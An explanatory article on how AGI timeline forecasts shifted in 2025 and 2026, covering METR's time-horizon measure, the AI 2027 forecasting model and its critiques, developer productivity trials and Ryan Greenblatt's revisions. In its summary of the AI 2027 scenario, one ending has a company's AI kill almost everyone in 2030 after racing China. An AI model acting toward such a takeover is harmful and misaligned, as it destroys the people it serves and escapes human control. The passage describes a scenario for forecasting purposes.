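# How AGI forecasts changed after the 2025 claims of an AI slowdown

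## How AGI forecasts are made and read

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do nearly any intellectual work that people can do. Researchers, forecasting platforms and AI companies publish estimates of when it will arrive, called AGI timelines. At the start of 2025, some of the best-known timelines pointed to the next few years. Later that year, many commentators concluded that progress in AI had stalled. Most of the people who had expected AGI soon then pushed their dates back, and most of those who did so moved them forward again in 2026. Whether they were right to change their forecasts depends on whether they had good reasons each time.

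The claims of a slowdown grew loudest after 7 August 2025, when OpenAI released its long-awaited model GPT-5. A year later, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Rob Wiblin recalls that GPT-5 was on the existing trend but the public saw it as "a massive flop". Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, seemed to generalise less than people had hoped, and most users found AI agents too unreliable to leave alone with a task. Benchmark results gave little support to the idea that AI was slowing. Wiblin points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines some 40 tests and rose two to three times faster after September 2024 than in the years before. He adds that other analyses of the data show a smaller acceleration, but none shows AI slowing in late 2025. A forecaster could therefore be disappointed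 by 2025 without believing that progress had stalled. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, written less than two weeks after the launch, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) thought the year's progress was somewhat faster than the historical rate, but without the very large jumps he had considered possible.

### One forecast, three dates

A timeline is a probability distribution over the possible dates for AGI, with probabilities that add up to 100%. For example, a hypothetical forecaster writing at the end of 2025 might consider only six possible arrival years, which keeps the arithmetic simple.

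| Year | Chance | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5% | 5% |
| 2027 | 30% | 35% |
| 2028 | 10% | 45% |
| 2029 | 15% | 60% |
| 2035 | 25% | 85% |
| 2060 | 15% | 100% |

Journalists could accurately report three different dates from her forecast. Her mode, the single most likely year, is 2027. Her median, the first year by which she gives AGI at least an even chance of arriving, is 2029. Her mean, the average of the years weighted by their probabilities, falls in 2034.

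The mean depends heavily on the late tail of the distribution. If a forecaster moves the last 15% of her probability from 2060 to 2100, the mean rises by six years, but the mode and median don't change. If she gives any probability to AGI never arriving, the mean is no longer finite. This is a good reason to quote medians, preferably with a percentile or two on either side.

When a year passes without AGI, a forecaster's median moves later even if her view of AI has not changed, which matters for reading the revisions of 2025. Suppose 2026 and 2027 pass without AGI and our forecaster learns nothing else. She has to remove the first two rows and scale up the rest, which leaves her with a 38% chance of AGI by the end of 2029 and 77% by 2035. Her median is now 2035, though the gaps between her six dates exaggerate the jump. The effect of 2025 alone was small for someone who had put only a few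 percent on AGI arriving that year.

### Which milestone the date belongs to

Forecasters also predict the dates of different events. The table lists the main ones, roughly in the order people expect them. Several come from the AI Futures Project, the small forecasting group that published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025.

| Milestone | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Superhuman Coder (SC) | AI does the coding for AI research as well as a company's best engineer, much faster and in many copies. The April 2025 forecasts behind *AI 2027* used this milestone |
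| Automated Coder (AC) | An AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | A company would rather rely only on automated AI researchers than on the best human researchers working without AI |
| Full automation of AI research | AI can do all the research and development work of an AI company |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI matches or beats the leading human experts in almost every kind of cognitive work. This is the AI Futures Project's working definition of AGI |
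| Superintelligence | AI is vastly better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks |

The stretch from automated AI research or AGI to superintelligence is called takeoff. A forecaster may expect the whole sequence, from the first milestone to the last, to take a couple of years or a decade. Wiblin gives two reasons to expect gaps. First, coding is only part of AI research, and staff spend less of their time on it as AI takes it over, so the messier parts could be automated many years later. Second, a company that had automated its entire staff would still need computer chips to run experiments, and chips may already be the tighter constraint. Those who expect a short sequence reply that AI able to do research will speed up each later step. Readers therefore can't infer much about a person's date for superintelligence from their date for the Automated Coder unless they also know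 that person's view of takeoff.

Small changes of wording can move an answer by decades. In a 2023 survey, Katja Grace and her colleagues asked thousands of published AI researchers when AI would do every task better or more cheaply than humans, and also when it would be possible to automate all occupations. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by 80,000 Hours, reports that the respondents gave a 50% chance by 2047 for all tasks, but only a 20% chance by 2079 for all occupations. The gap is hard to defend, since an occupation is made up of tasks. The respondents were inconsistent in the same way when they gave AI a 25% chance of doing every task by the early 2030s but a 5% chance of doing an AI researcher's job by 2033.

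### METR's time horizon

Much of the argument about AGI timelines since 2025 centers on a graph that METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced in March 2025. The graph plots each model's time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take skilled humans. According to *Against the METR graph*, a Transformer article that argues against relying on the graph, the AI Futures Project has called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

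To measure it, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, put together 170 tasks. The shortest take a person a second or so, a typical eight-hour one is to speed up a tool for testing stock-trading strategies, and a few run to 30 hours. Professionals with about five years' experience attempted most of them, in more than 800 attempts that took 2,529 hours. The geometric mean of the successful times became the task's length, and for 21 tasks the researchers fell back on estimates. Each AI agent then tried each task about eight times. For each agent Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve, which one can write as

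$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where *p* is the chance of success and *t* the human time for the task. The fit finds the other two numbers. When *t* equals *h* the chance is exactly one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *β* sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. GPT-2, from 2019, came out at two seconds and OpenAI's o3, from 2025, at about 110 minutes. Over those six years the horizon doubled roughly every seven months.

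The 80% horizon comes from the same curve, and Kwa and colleagues found it four to six times shorter. A factor of five corresponds to a *β* of about 0.86. With that *β*, a model with a 50% horizon of two hours has an 80% horizon of 24 minutes and, if the curve holds that far out, a 95% horizon of four minutes. Kwa and colleagues had too few tasks to measure the 95% horizon with any confidence. The thirtyfold gap between the 50% and 95% horizons matters less to a forecaster than its size suggests, because it is about five doublings, or under two years at a doubling time of four months.

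A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works, since agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at that length is an average, and the AI's chance of success varies from task to task. METR's running page of results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so retrying helps only with that last group.

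METR and others know the measure's limits well. Its tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score the answers. Toby Ord notes in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successful attempts, works best on such tasks. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) and related work, METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at very different levels. The human times also come from newcomers. On a sample of METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, and the AI agents' results fitted the contractors' times. Agents did worse on "messier" tasks, such as those with unclear feedback or a changing environment, although Kwa and colleagues saw no sign that progress on them was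 levelling off.

The statistics have also had critics. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data with a more flexible curve and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. A rise from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller advance than a rise from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tested how uncertainty in the human times affects the results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That factor is 1.2 doublings, so it would move an extrapolated date by only about five months at a four-month doubling time. The choice of which horizon counts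 as AGI, or as automated coding, can easily shift the date by more.

By early 2026 the models were also becoming too capable for the tasks to measure reliably. In January Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that by March Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, up from about five for the leading model when she made the forecast. The 95% confidence interval for the Opus 4.6 estimate was 5.3 to 66 hours. From May, METR warned on its page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

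In November METR published results from a harder set of tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months and found that the best models could now finish tasks with checkable answers that take a person several working days. Most of the human times behind these figures are estimates, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), so the task lengths are more doubtful than the rate of growth. METR also added a few tasks that call for judgment. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a digest of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Even there, the newest models had improved from "clearly below the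 bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year.

At the end of 2026, the main dispute about the graph is how much of this carries over to ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the author and investor Ramez Naam (2026) used figures that OpenAI and Google had released on their own staff's use of AI to calculate that extrapolations from METR's data overstate the 80% horizon on real work 33-fold at OpenAI and 41-fold at Google. The size of the gap should not be taken at face value, because the 80% horizon is very sensitive to requests that are impossible or hopelessly vague. If more than one in five real requests is like that, no model has an 80% horizon at all. A smaller, constant share of such requests would lower the horizon without slowing its growth, so it would not explain Naam's other finding, that OpenAI's horizon grew far more slowly between June and October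 than the extrapolations imply. That finding is more serious for timelines, though it covers a few months at one company.

### Who makes the forecasts

The heads of AI companies see the next generation of models before anyone else. 80,000 Hours says they have been among the most accurate about recent progress but too optimistic over the longer run. They are raising money on the strength of their predictions, they rarely define AGI carefully, and they would not have become chief executives in this industry without being bullish about AI.

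Academic surveys reach a much wider group, with less selection for enthusiasm, but most respondents have no practice in forecasting and may think about the question for only a few minutes. So far, they have tended to expect progress later than it came. In 2022 they expected AI to write simple Python code around 2027, and it could do so by 2024 at the latest.

Crowds of practised forecasters have a good record on political and economic events a few months or years ahead, but nobody knows whether that skill extends to an unprecedented event decades away. The best-known crowd is on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, whose AGI question had nearly 2,000 responses and a median of 2033 in February 2026. Its definition requires robotic skills but not the ability to carry out long projects. Forecasts depend heavily on who is in the crowd. In 2022, 33 superforecasters (people with outstanding records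 on political questions) gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2048. A year later Samotsvety, a team of superforecasters with a strong interest in AI, gave about 28% by 2030. Both used the Metaculus definition, so the 18-year gap is not due to wording. The release of ChatGPT between the two forecasts explains some of it, and the rest is presumably due to who was answering.

Traders on prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi bet real money, which discourages careless forecasts. Manifold, a similar site, uses play money. But prices on distant events are hard to read as probabilities. Someone who thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within five years, and who could earn 4% a year elsewhere, should pay only about 41 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if it does, unless the exchange pays interest. Few people trade such contracts, and those who do are betting on the exact terms of the question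 as well as on AI.

AI safety researchers, whose revisions drew the most attention in 2025, usually publish their reasoning along with their dates, often as a model that anyone can run with different numbers. This lets outsiders see which input changed when the researchers revise a forecast. They are also a small group, and many took up the work because they thought dangerous AI might come soon. They read one another's work and rely on the same METR graph, so if five of them revise their forecasts in the same direction, that may be little more evidence than a single revision.

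## January to July 2025: short forecasts, AI 2027 and its first corrections

At the start of 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who founded the AI Futures Project, had a median forecast of 2027 for AGI, which he had held since late 2022. His colleague Eli Lifland had moved his median from 2060 in 2021 to 2050 in July 2022, 2038 in January 2024 and 2032 in December 2024.

OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 and announced the next, o3, in December. Their results in mathematics and programming suggested that companies could keep improving AI through reinforcement learning, at a time when training ever larger models seemed to be bringing smaller gains. This mattered to forecasters because METR's data showed the time horizon doubling about every three and a half months from 2024, twice as fast as over the whole period since 2019. Extrapolating the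 newer rate halves the time needed to reach a given horizon, but that rate rested on only a few models. Lifland moved his own forecast to 2032 because early runs of a forecasting model he was building gave earlier dates than he expected, and because AI scored better than he would have guessed on RE-Bench, METR's set of research-engineering tasks.

Kokotajlo moved his forecast later, to 2028, in February, after Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, then a part-time intern at METR, convinced him that an AI with top benchmark scores would still have several gaps to close before it could replace engineers. Lifland moved his own forecast earlier, to 2031, in April, when the model was finished.

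### The scenario and its date

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. In April, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described what that might look like. In its story, the AI agents of a fictional American company, OpenBrain, are unreliable in 2025 and get steadily better at coding in 2026. Early in 2027 the agents can do nearly all of the company's coding, and China steals the leading model. AI then does more and more of the research that produces its successors, and becomes superintelligent about a year after automating coding. In one of the story's two endings, OpenBrain keeps racing China, and its AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down for a few months, switches to a safer design and builds AI that does what it is meant to do.

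In AXRP's episode *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland recalled that the year in the title was Kokotajlo's median when they began writing in early 2024. Kokotajlo thought that AI was already very good at most things other than long projects, that companies had barely begun training it for those, and that a few more orders of magnitude of such training might be enough. By publication his median had moved later, but 2027 was still his mode, and moving the story by a year would have meant a lot of rewriting.

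At the launch, Scott Alexander, the blogger who wrote the final text, suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that people read the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning there was about a one-in-five chance of events moving at least that quickly. Many readers still took 2027 as the team's central forecast. In November 2025 the team explained in a note added to the scenario that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

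### Two routes to a Superhuman Coder

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, estimated when the leading company would have a Superhuman Coder. An AI qualifies only if the company can use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many copies of it as the company has research engineers, with each copy finishing coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best engineer.

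Their first method, time-horizon extension, extends the trend in METR's graph. In March 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes. Lifland guessed that a Superhuman Coder would need a horizon of ten working years on METR's tasks, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years. He thought six months would be enough on a company's real work, but he set a longer horizon for METR's tasks because they are tidier and METR's human times come from people new to the code. Jurkovic thought a month and a half on METR's tasks would be enough.

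With 2,000 hours in a working year, ten years is a little over 16 doublings from 15 minutes. Both men's central estimate of the doubling time was 4.5 months, so steady growth would reach Lifland's threshold after about six years, in 2031. Jurkovic's threshold is ten doublings away, so the same growth would reach it in late 2028.

Neither Lifland nor Jurkovic was confident that growth would be steady. Lifland gave 45% to a steady exponential, 45% to a "superexponential" curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and 10% to a curve that slows down. On the superexponential curve, his 16 doublings take just over three years instead of six. Both forecasters then added about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracted about one month because companies' in-house models are better than their released ones. They also sped up the whole path to account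 for AI's help with AI research. Lifland assumed that a Superhuman Coder would make algorithmic progress 8.5 times as fast, with the speedup growing gradually until then. Since most inputs were ranges, they ran the calculation thousands of times with values drawn from those ranges.

The second method, "benchmarks and gaps", starts with RE-Bench. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 0.6, close to the median of 0.66 for people who had eight hours. Lifland and Jurkovic put the best human at about 1.5, and a curve fitted to past record scores reached that level during 2026. An AI at that level would still need to close a series of gaps. Lifland, Jurkovic and forecasters from the company FutureSearch estimated how many months each gap would take to close at the 2024 pace of progress. The table gives their medians.

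| Gap still to close after RE-Bench | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long tasks with 80% reliability | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague goals, with no ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several interacting projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills particular to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Speed and cost | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

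Lifland's figures add up to about three and a half years and FutureSearch's to more than six, before accounting for AI speeding up the work. *Comments on AI 2027*, a LessWrong post, objects that this way of forecasting has a poor record, because people discover new gaps once AI has closed the old ones. The reply was that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from what a Superhuman Coder needs. The forecasters allowed for such surprises in the "anything else" row, where Jurkovic's allowance of three months looks too small.

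The next table shows the resulting median dates for the Superhuman Coder, with 80% intervals in brackets.

| | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon extension | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | no estimate |
| Benchmarks and gaps | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| All things considered | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

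Lifland's modes were earlier than his medians, at 2026 by the first method and 2027 by the second. The forecasts in the last row of the table are judgments. Lifland went later than either of his results because the model might be flawed or incomplete. FutureSearch added about a year because, according to *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, governments might intervene, leading companies might stumble, and those companies might not make a Superhuman Coder their first priority. Lifland allowed one more year between the Superhuman Coder and AGI to reach 2031.

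### What the critics found

Corrections began within weeks. Peter Johnson, one of the model's first critics, suggested or inspired changes that Lifland made in May and put on the website in June. The biggest change, a better treatment of diminishing returns (research getting harder as the easy ideas run out), moved the first method's median by 13 months. Together, the changes moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to February 2029 by the first method and from December 2028 to March 2030 by the second. The modes moved by a year at most, so 2027 was still one of the most likely years.

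On 19 June titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, went through both the text and the code. The writer, a computational physicist, objected above all to the superexponential curve. If the first doubling takes a time *T*₀ and each later one is shorter by a fraction *α*, then *n* doublings take

$$t_n = T_0\,\frac{1-(1-\alpha)^n}{\alpha}$$

The total never exceeds *T*₀/*α*, however large *n* becomes. With *T*₀ = 4.5 months and *α* = 10%, that limit is 45 months, so AI would reach an infinite time horizon around the end of 2028 regardless of its starting horizon or the threshold it had to reach. A Reddit user tried a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. The simulated Superhuman Coder still arrived most often in mid-2026, and the median arrival was 2035.

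In the runs that use this curve, the present ability of AI makes very little difference to the result, which is a serious weakness in a model meant to extrapolate from data. Lifland replied that anyone who lowered the starting point so far should also lower the 45% chance of superexponential growth, since the case for such growth is stronger at long horizons. His May version made the chance rise with the horizon. The critic found no more evidence for this change than for the original fixed chance.

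The case for superexponential growth is mainly conceptual. An AI that was better than people at everything would presumably succeed at tasks of any length, so its horizon would be infinite, which steady exponential growth never reaches. Skills such as planning and noticing mistakes help with every long task, so going from 100-year tasks to 500-year ones should take fewer new skills than going from one minute to five. But titotal pointed out that AI learns from examples, which are plentiful for short tasks and scarce for long ones. An amateur with tutorials can do a one-week job, but a one-year job takes someone with years of experience.

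The AI 2027 team continued to defend superexponential growth. In late 2025, they wrote in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* that they should have given it a probability above 45%, and by 2026 Lifland gave it about 90%. Their argument is a good reason to expect acceleration eventually, but a Superhuman Coder in 2027 requires it soon, and the argument gives little indication of when it would start. Lifland told AXRP that the shape of the curve is very hard to set and that this is one of the method's two biggest limitations.

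The data also could not show which curve was right. The critic fitted two accelerating curves to METR's 11 points and got almost equally good fits, but one gave an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. Six curves, each with a plausible rationale, reached Jurkovic's threshold at dates from mid-2026 to 2031, or never. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, welcomed the critique in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, but thought it demanded too close a match with past data in several places. That objection is reasonable for a model of unprecedented events. But with so few data points, the dates depended mostly on the forecasters' intuitions, and the charts and simulations made that easy to miss.

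Some faults were more obvious. The simulation used dates the forecasters had chosen themselves instead of the RE-Bench curve. A graph the team had shared widely as its prediction did not come from the model. One argument for superexponential growth cited the shrinking delay between training a model and releasing it, which was, if anything, evidence against such growth. Lifland and Kokotajlo agreed to correct the graph, explain the RE-Bench dates and drop the argument, and they paid the critic $500. They defended choosing the dates by judgment because they saw no reason to ignore what they knew beyond the fitted curve.

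The mistake with the largest effect was in the code for how much AI speeds up research. If AI makes algorithmic progress 1.1 times as fast today and 8.5 times as fast once there is a Superhuman Coder, the extra speed grows from 0.1 to 7.5. Lifland and Jurkovic meant this extra speed to grow exponentially, which gives a multiplier of 1.87 halfway there. The code instead applied the growth to the whole multiplier and got 3.06, so AI sped up its own development far too early in the simulation. Fixing this moved the median by about nine months. With the May changes included, Lifland's median by the first method went from August 2027 to November 2029, and his chance of a Superhuman Coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

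The critic and Lifland also disagreed about what such a model is for. The critic had seen people base life decisions on AI 2027 and advised them to make plans that would hold up under extreme uncertainty. Lifland replied that nobody can avoid relying on some timeline, since someone who starts law school because AGI is too speculative to think about is in effect assuming that it is far off. *The practical value of flawed models*, a third party's response on LessWrong, adds that extreme uncertainty should leave a real chance of AGI within our lifetimes, which most people's plans ignore. Both replies are fair reasons to take early dates seriously, but a reader could do that without trusting the model's medians.

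### METR's trial of experienced developers

In July, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) added evidence from outside the model. It reported a randomised trial that METR had run between February and June with 16 developers, who worked on large, mature open-source projects to which each had contributed for five years on average. The developers listed 246 tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, which took about two hours each. The researchers randomly assigned each task to be done with or without access to AI. When AI was allowed, most developers chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, among the best tools then available.

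The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had saved them 20%. They actually took 19% longer when they could use it, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Outside experts had predicted larger savings than the developers did, with economists expecting 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%. Screen recordings showed that developers with AI spent less time writing code and searching for information, and more time writing prompts, waiting for the AI and checking its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. The slowdown was larger on tasks they knew well, where they needed less help and the AI lacked much of their knowledge of the project.

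The result cast doubt on the early part of the feedback loop in timelines forecasts. Lifland and Jurkovic had assumed that AI was already making algorithmic progress around 10% faster. If AI was slowing expert programmers down, that speedup might not have begun, and good benchmark scores were weaker evidence of usefulness in real work than they seemed. But the trial could not show that this was true at AI companies. It covered few people, on projects where an outsider's help is least useful, and Becker and colleagues warned that the same tools might well save time on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

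Later work suggests that the slowdown did not last. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first group. In February METR (2026) reported that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the new recruits 4% less, though both confidence intervals include zero. A separate analysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), puts the overall speedup at 6%. METR's sample was also skewed, largely because AI tools had become so successful. Some developers refused to take part because they would have to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. It concluded that the true speedup was probably larger than its estimates, but that the data were very weak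 evidence of how much larger.

People's own estimates are much higher. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, the median respondent thought AI made them three times as fast, and median estimates of the increase in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Respondents put the gain in March 2025 at 1.3 times. At that time, the developers in the first trial were working more slowly with AI but thought they were working faster. The two groups did different work, so the figures don't directly contradict each other, but they are a reason to discount self-reported speedups.

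In July, Lifland moved his AGI median from 2031 to 2033, citing the corrections to the model and the slowdown in METR's trial. Kokotajlo's median was still 2028. Lifland's revision, the first large one of the year, came before GPT-5 was released, so it was not a response to GPT-5's reception. Much of it was not a response to AI news of any kind, because without the errors in the model, the same evidence would already have produced a later forecast in April.

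## August 2025: how safety researchers revised after GPT-5

In late July 2025, shortly before OpenAI released GPT-5, Ryan Greenblatt wrote down what he expected of it and which results would change his mind. He works at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under human control. Because he recorded his expectations in advance and published his calculations afterwards, his August revision is the easiest of the year to check.

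### What Greenblatt expected from GPT-5

In *Should we update against seeing relatively fast AI progress in 2025 and 2026?* (2025), Greenblatt recalled why he had thought, around the time OpenAI announced o3, that 2025 might bring very fast progress. Companies were still using little computing power for reinforcement learning, so they could increase it quickly. OpenAI did not seem to have tried hard to train its models on agentic software engineering, in which an AI carries out a programming job over many steps, and doing so might bring rapid gains. Some larger pretraining runs (the first stage of training, on huge amounts of text) might also have failed for accidental reasons that companies could fix.

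By July he had begun to doubt this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 were somewhat worse than he would have expected if reinforcement learning on programming were an easy way to improve models, though Anthropic might have been worse at it than OpenAI. He had seen no model that was much better because of its pretraining. OpenAI had released nothing much better than o3 at software engineering in the seven months since announcing it, and he now suspected that the company had already trained o3 heavily on such work. He worried that he was relying on old beliefs and should already have revised his forecast further.

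OpenAI was rumoured to have built GPT-5 with practical software engineering in mind, which would make it a good test of whether fast progress was continuing. Greenblatt started from o3, which had come out four months earlier with a 50% time horizon of about an hour and a half. At the faster rate of 2024 and 2025, the horizon would have doubled since then, to three hours. He lowered that to 2.75 hours, partly because Opus 4 had disappointed him. A horizon above six hours, two doublings beyond o3, would be a large jump and a reason to expect more fast progress. A result below the trend would be evidence against fast progress, but it would be harder to recognise, because a two-hour horizon is difficult to distinguish from a three-hour one.

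METR estimated GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of 1 to 4.5 hours. Its 80% horizon was 25 minutes, up from a previous best of 20 minutes, with an interval of 8 to 65 minutes. A commenter on Greenblatt's July post noted that the 50% figure rises to 2 hours 41 minutes when runs that failed for spurious reasons are excluded, almost exactly what Greenblatt had predicted.

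GPT-5 therefore surprised him very little, and he told a reader on Redwood Research's blog that most of his revision did not come from it. He used the launch as an occasion to write up the whole year. In January he had given real weight to the possibility that by August the best models would have an eight-hour horizon and would nearly max out SWE-bench Verified, a test made of real software problems, but this did not happen. Eight hours is 1.8 doublings beyond GPT-5, or about ten months of progress at the rate he later forecast.

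### From METR's figures to dates

In his August post, Greenblatt calculated that the time horizon had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, every 185 days in 2024 and every 210 days over the longer run, which matches the seven months that Kwa and colleagues had reported. Progress in 2025 was about 50% faster than the long-run rate. But he thought the data also fit a one-time jump when o3 came out, followed by a return to roughly the old pace.

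METR's figures at the time support that reading. METR estimated o3's time horizon at 92 minutes, somewhat below the 110 in Kwa and colleagues' paper. GPT-5 reached 137 minutes 113 days later, a little over half a doubling, which implies a doubling time of almost 200 days. Two models with such wide confidence intervals can't establish a rate, but they are a good reason not to extrapolate the 135-day doubling time. Greenblatt settled on a doubling time of 170 days for the next two years or so.

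If the horizon is now *H*₀ and doubles every *D* days, the time it takes to reach *H* is

$$t = D\,\log_2\frac{H}{H_0}$$

Two working weeks are 80 hours, which is 35 times GPT-5's 50% horizon, or 5.1 doublings. At 170 days per doubling, that takes until the end of December 2027, so Greenblatt expected two-week tasks at 50% reliability around the start of 2028. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 400 times GPT-5's 80% horizon, or 8.6 doublings. At the same rate, that takes four years. The table repeats the calculation from GPT-5's release date with the other doubling times in his post.

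| Doubling time | Two-week tasks at 50% | One-month tasks at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 96 days (needed for one-month tasks at 80% by 2028) | December 2026 | November 2027 |
| 135 days (the rate in 2025) | mid-2027 | October 2028 |
| 170 days (Greenblatt's forecast) | end of 2027 | August 2029 |
| 210 days (the long-run rate) | July 2028 | July 2030 |

His own figure of 96 days per doubling corresponds to exactly nine doublings between 20 August, when he published the post, and the start of 2028. With 8.6 doublings, each would have to take about 100 days, which makes no difference to his argument. Either rate is about twice as fast as the long-run trend, and he gave only a 25% chance of reaching one-month tasks at 80% reliability by the start of 2028.

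The August 2029 date depends more on the choice of doubling time than on the error in METR's measurement. Using either end of the confidence interval for GPT-5's 80% horizon moves the date eight months earlier or nine months later, while using the 2025 doubling time instead of the long-run one moves it by 21 months. Greenblatt put little trust in a four-year extrapolation. He expected growth in computing power to slow towards the end of the period, and thought progress might speed up as AI became more general. He also doubted that METR's tasks could measure horizons much beyond eight hours, so his longer figures refer to a hypothetical set of harder tasks of the same kind.

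His central estimate of a 170-day doubling time turned out to be too long. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues used METR's harder set of tasks and found a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or about 110 days, which is much closer to the rate he had thought unlikely than to his central estimate.

### Why the near-term chance fell most

Greenblatt's main milestone is the full automation of AI research, which is a later milestone than one-month tasks. At the start of 2025 he gave it about a 25% chance by the start of 2029 and 50% by the start of 2033. In August he lowered these estimates to about 15% and 45%, a relative drop of two-fifths for 2029 but only a tenth for 2033.

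To meet the 2029 date, AI would have to pass through several stages in a little over three years. After reaching one-month tasks at 80% reliability, it would have to automate research engineering, the programming side of AI research. Greenblatt thought this would probably take substantially more than another year, even with AI speeding up the work. Automating the rest of AI research might then take three months to a year and a half. His central guesses add up to a date between late 2031 and early 2033.

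He gave AI a 25% chance of reaching the first stage by the start of 2028 and thought it unlikely to get through the others in the following year. Even if half of those cases led to full automation by 2029, they would contribute only 12 or 13 of his 15 percentage points. The rest must come from less regular paths, and he wrote that most futures with full automation before 2028 now seemed to require a breakthrough that broke the trend.

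METR's graph doesn't show how likely a breakthrough is. One commenter on Greenblatt's July post estimated perhaps an 8% chance per year of a breakthrough that would lead to superhuman coders within a year or two. Another put the chance closer to 0.3% a year for 2025 to 2027. Someone who accepts all of Greenblatt's arithmetic could still end up well above or below his 15%.

Steady progress could still reach the milestone by 2033, so the forecast for that date falls less when the fastest scenarios become less likely. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a forecaster considers two cases, fast and ordinary progress, and cuts the chance of the fast case from 25% to 5% after eight months without a large jump.

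| | Chance of this case in January | Chance in August | Automation by 2029 in this case | Automation by 2033 in this case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | 25% | 5% | 60% | 80% |
| Ordinary progress | 75% | 95% | 13% | 40% |

Her overall chance for 2029 falls from 25% to 15%, and her chance for 2033 falls from 50% to 42%. If the year's results also make her more confident that ordinary progress will continue, and she raises its 40% to 43%, her chance for 2033 rises to 45%. These are Greenblatt's numbers, though he did not say he got them this way.

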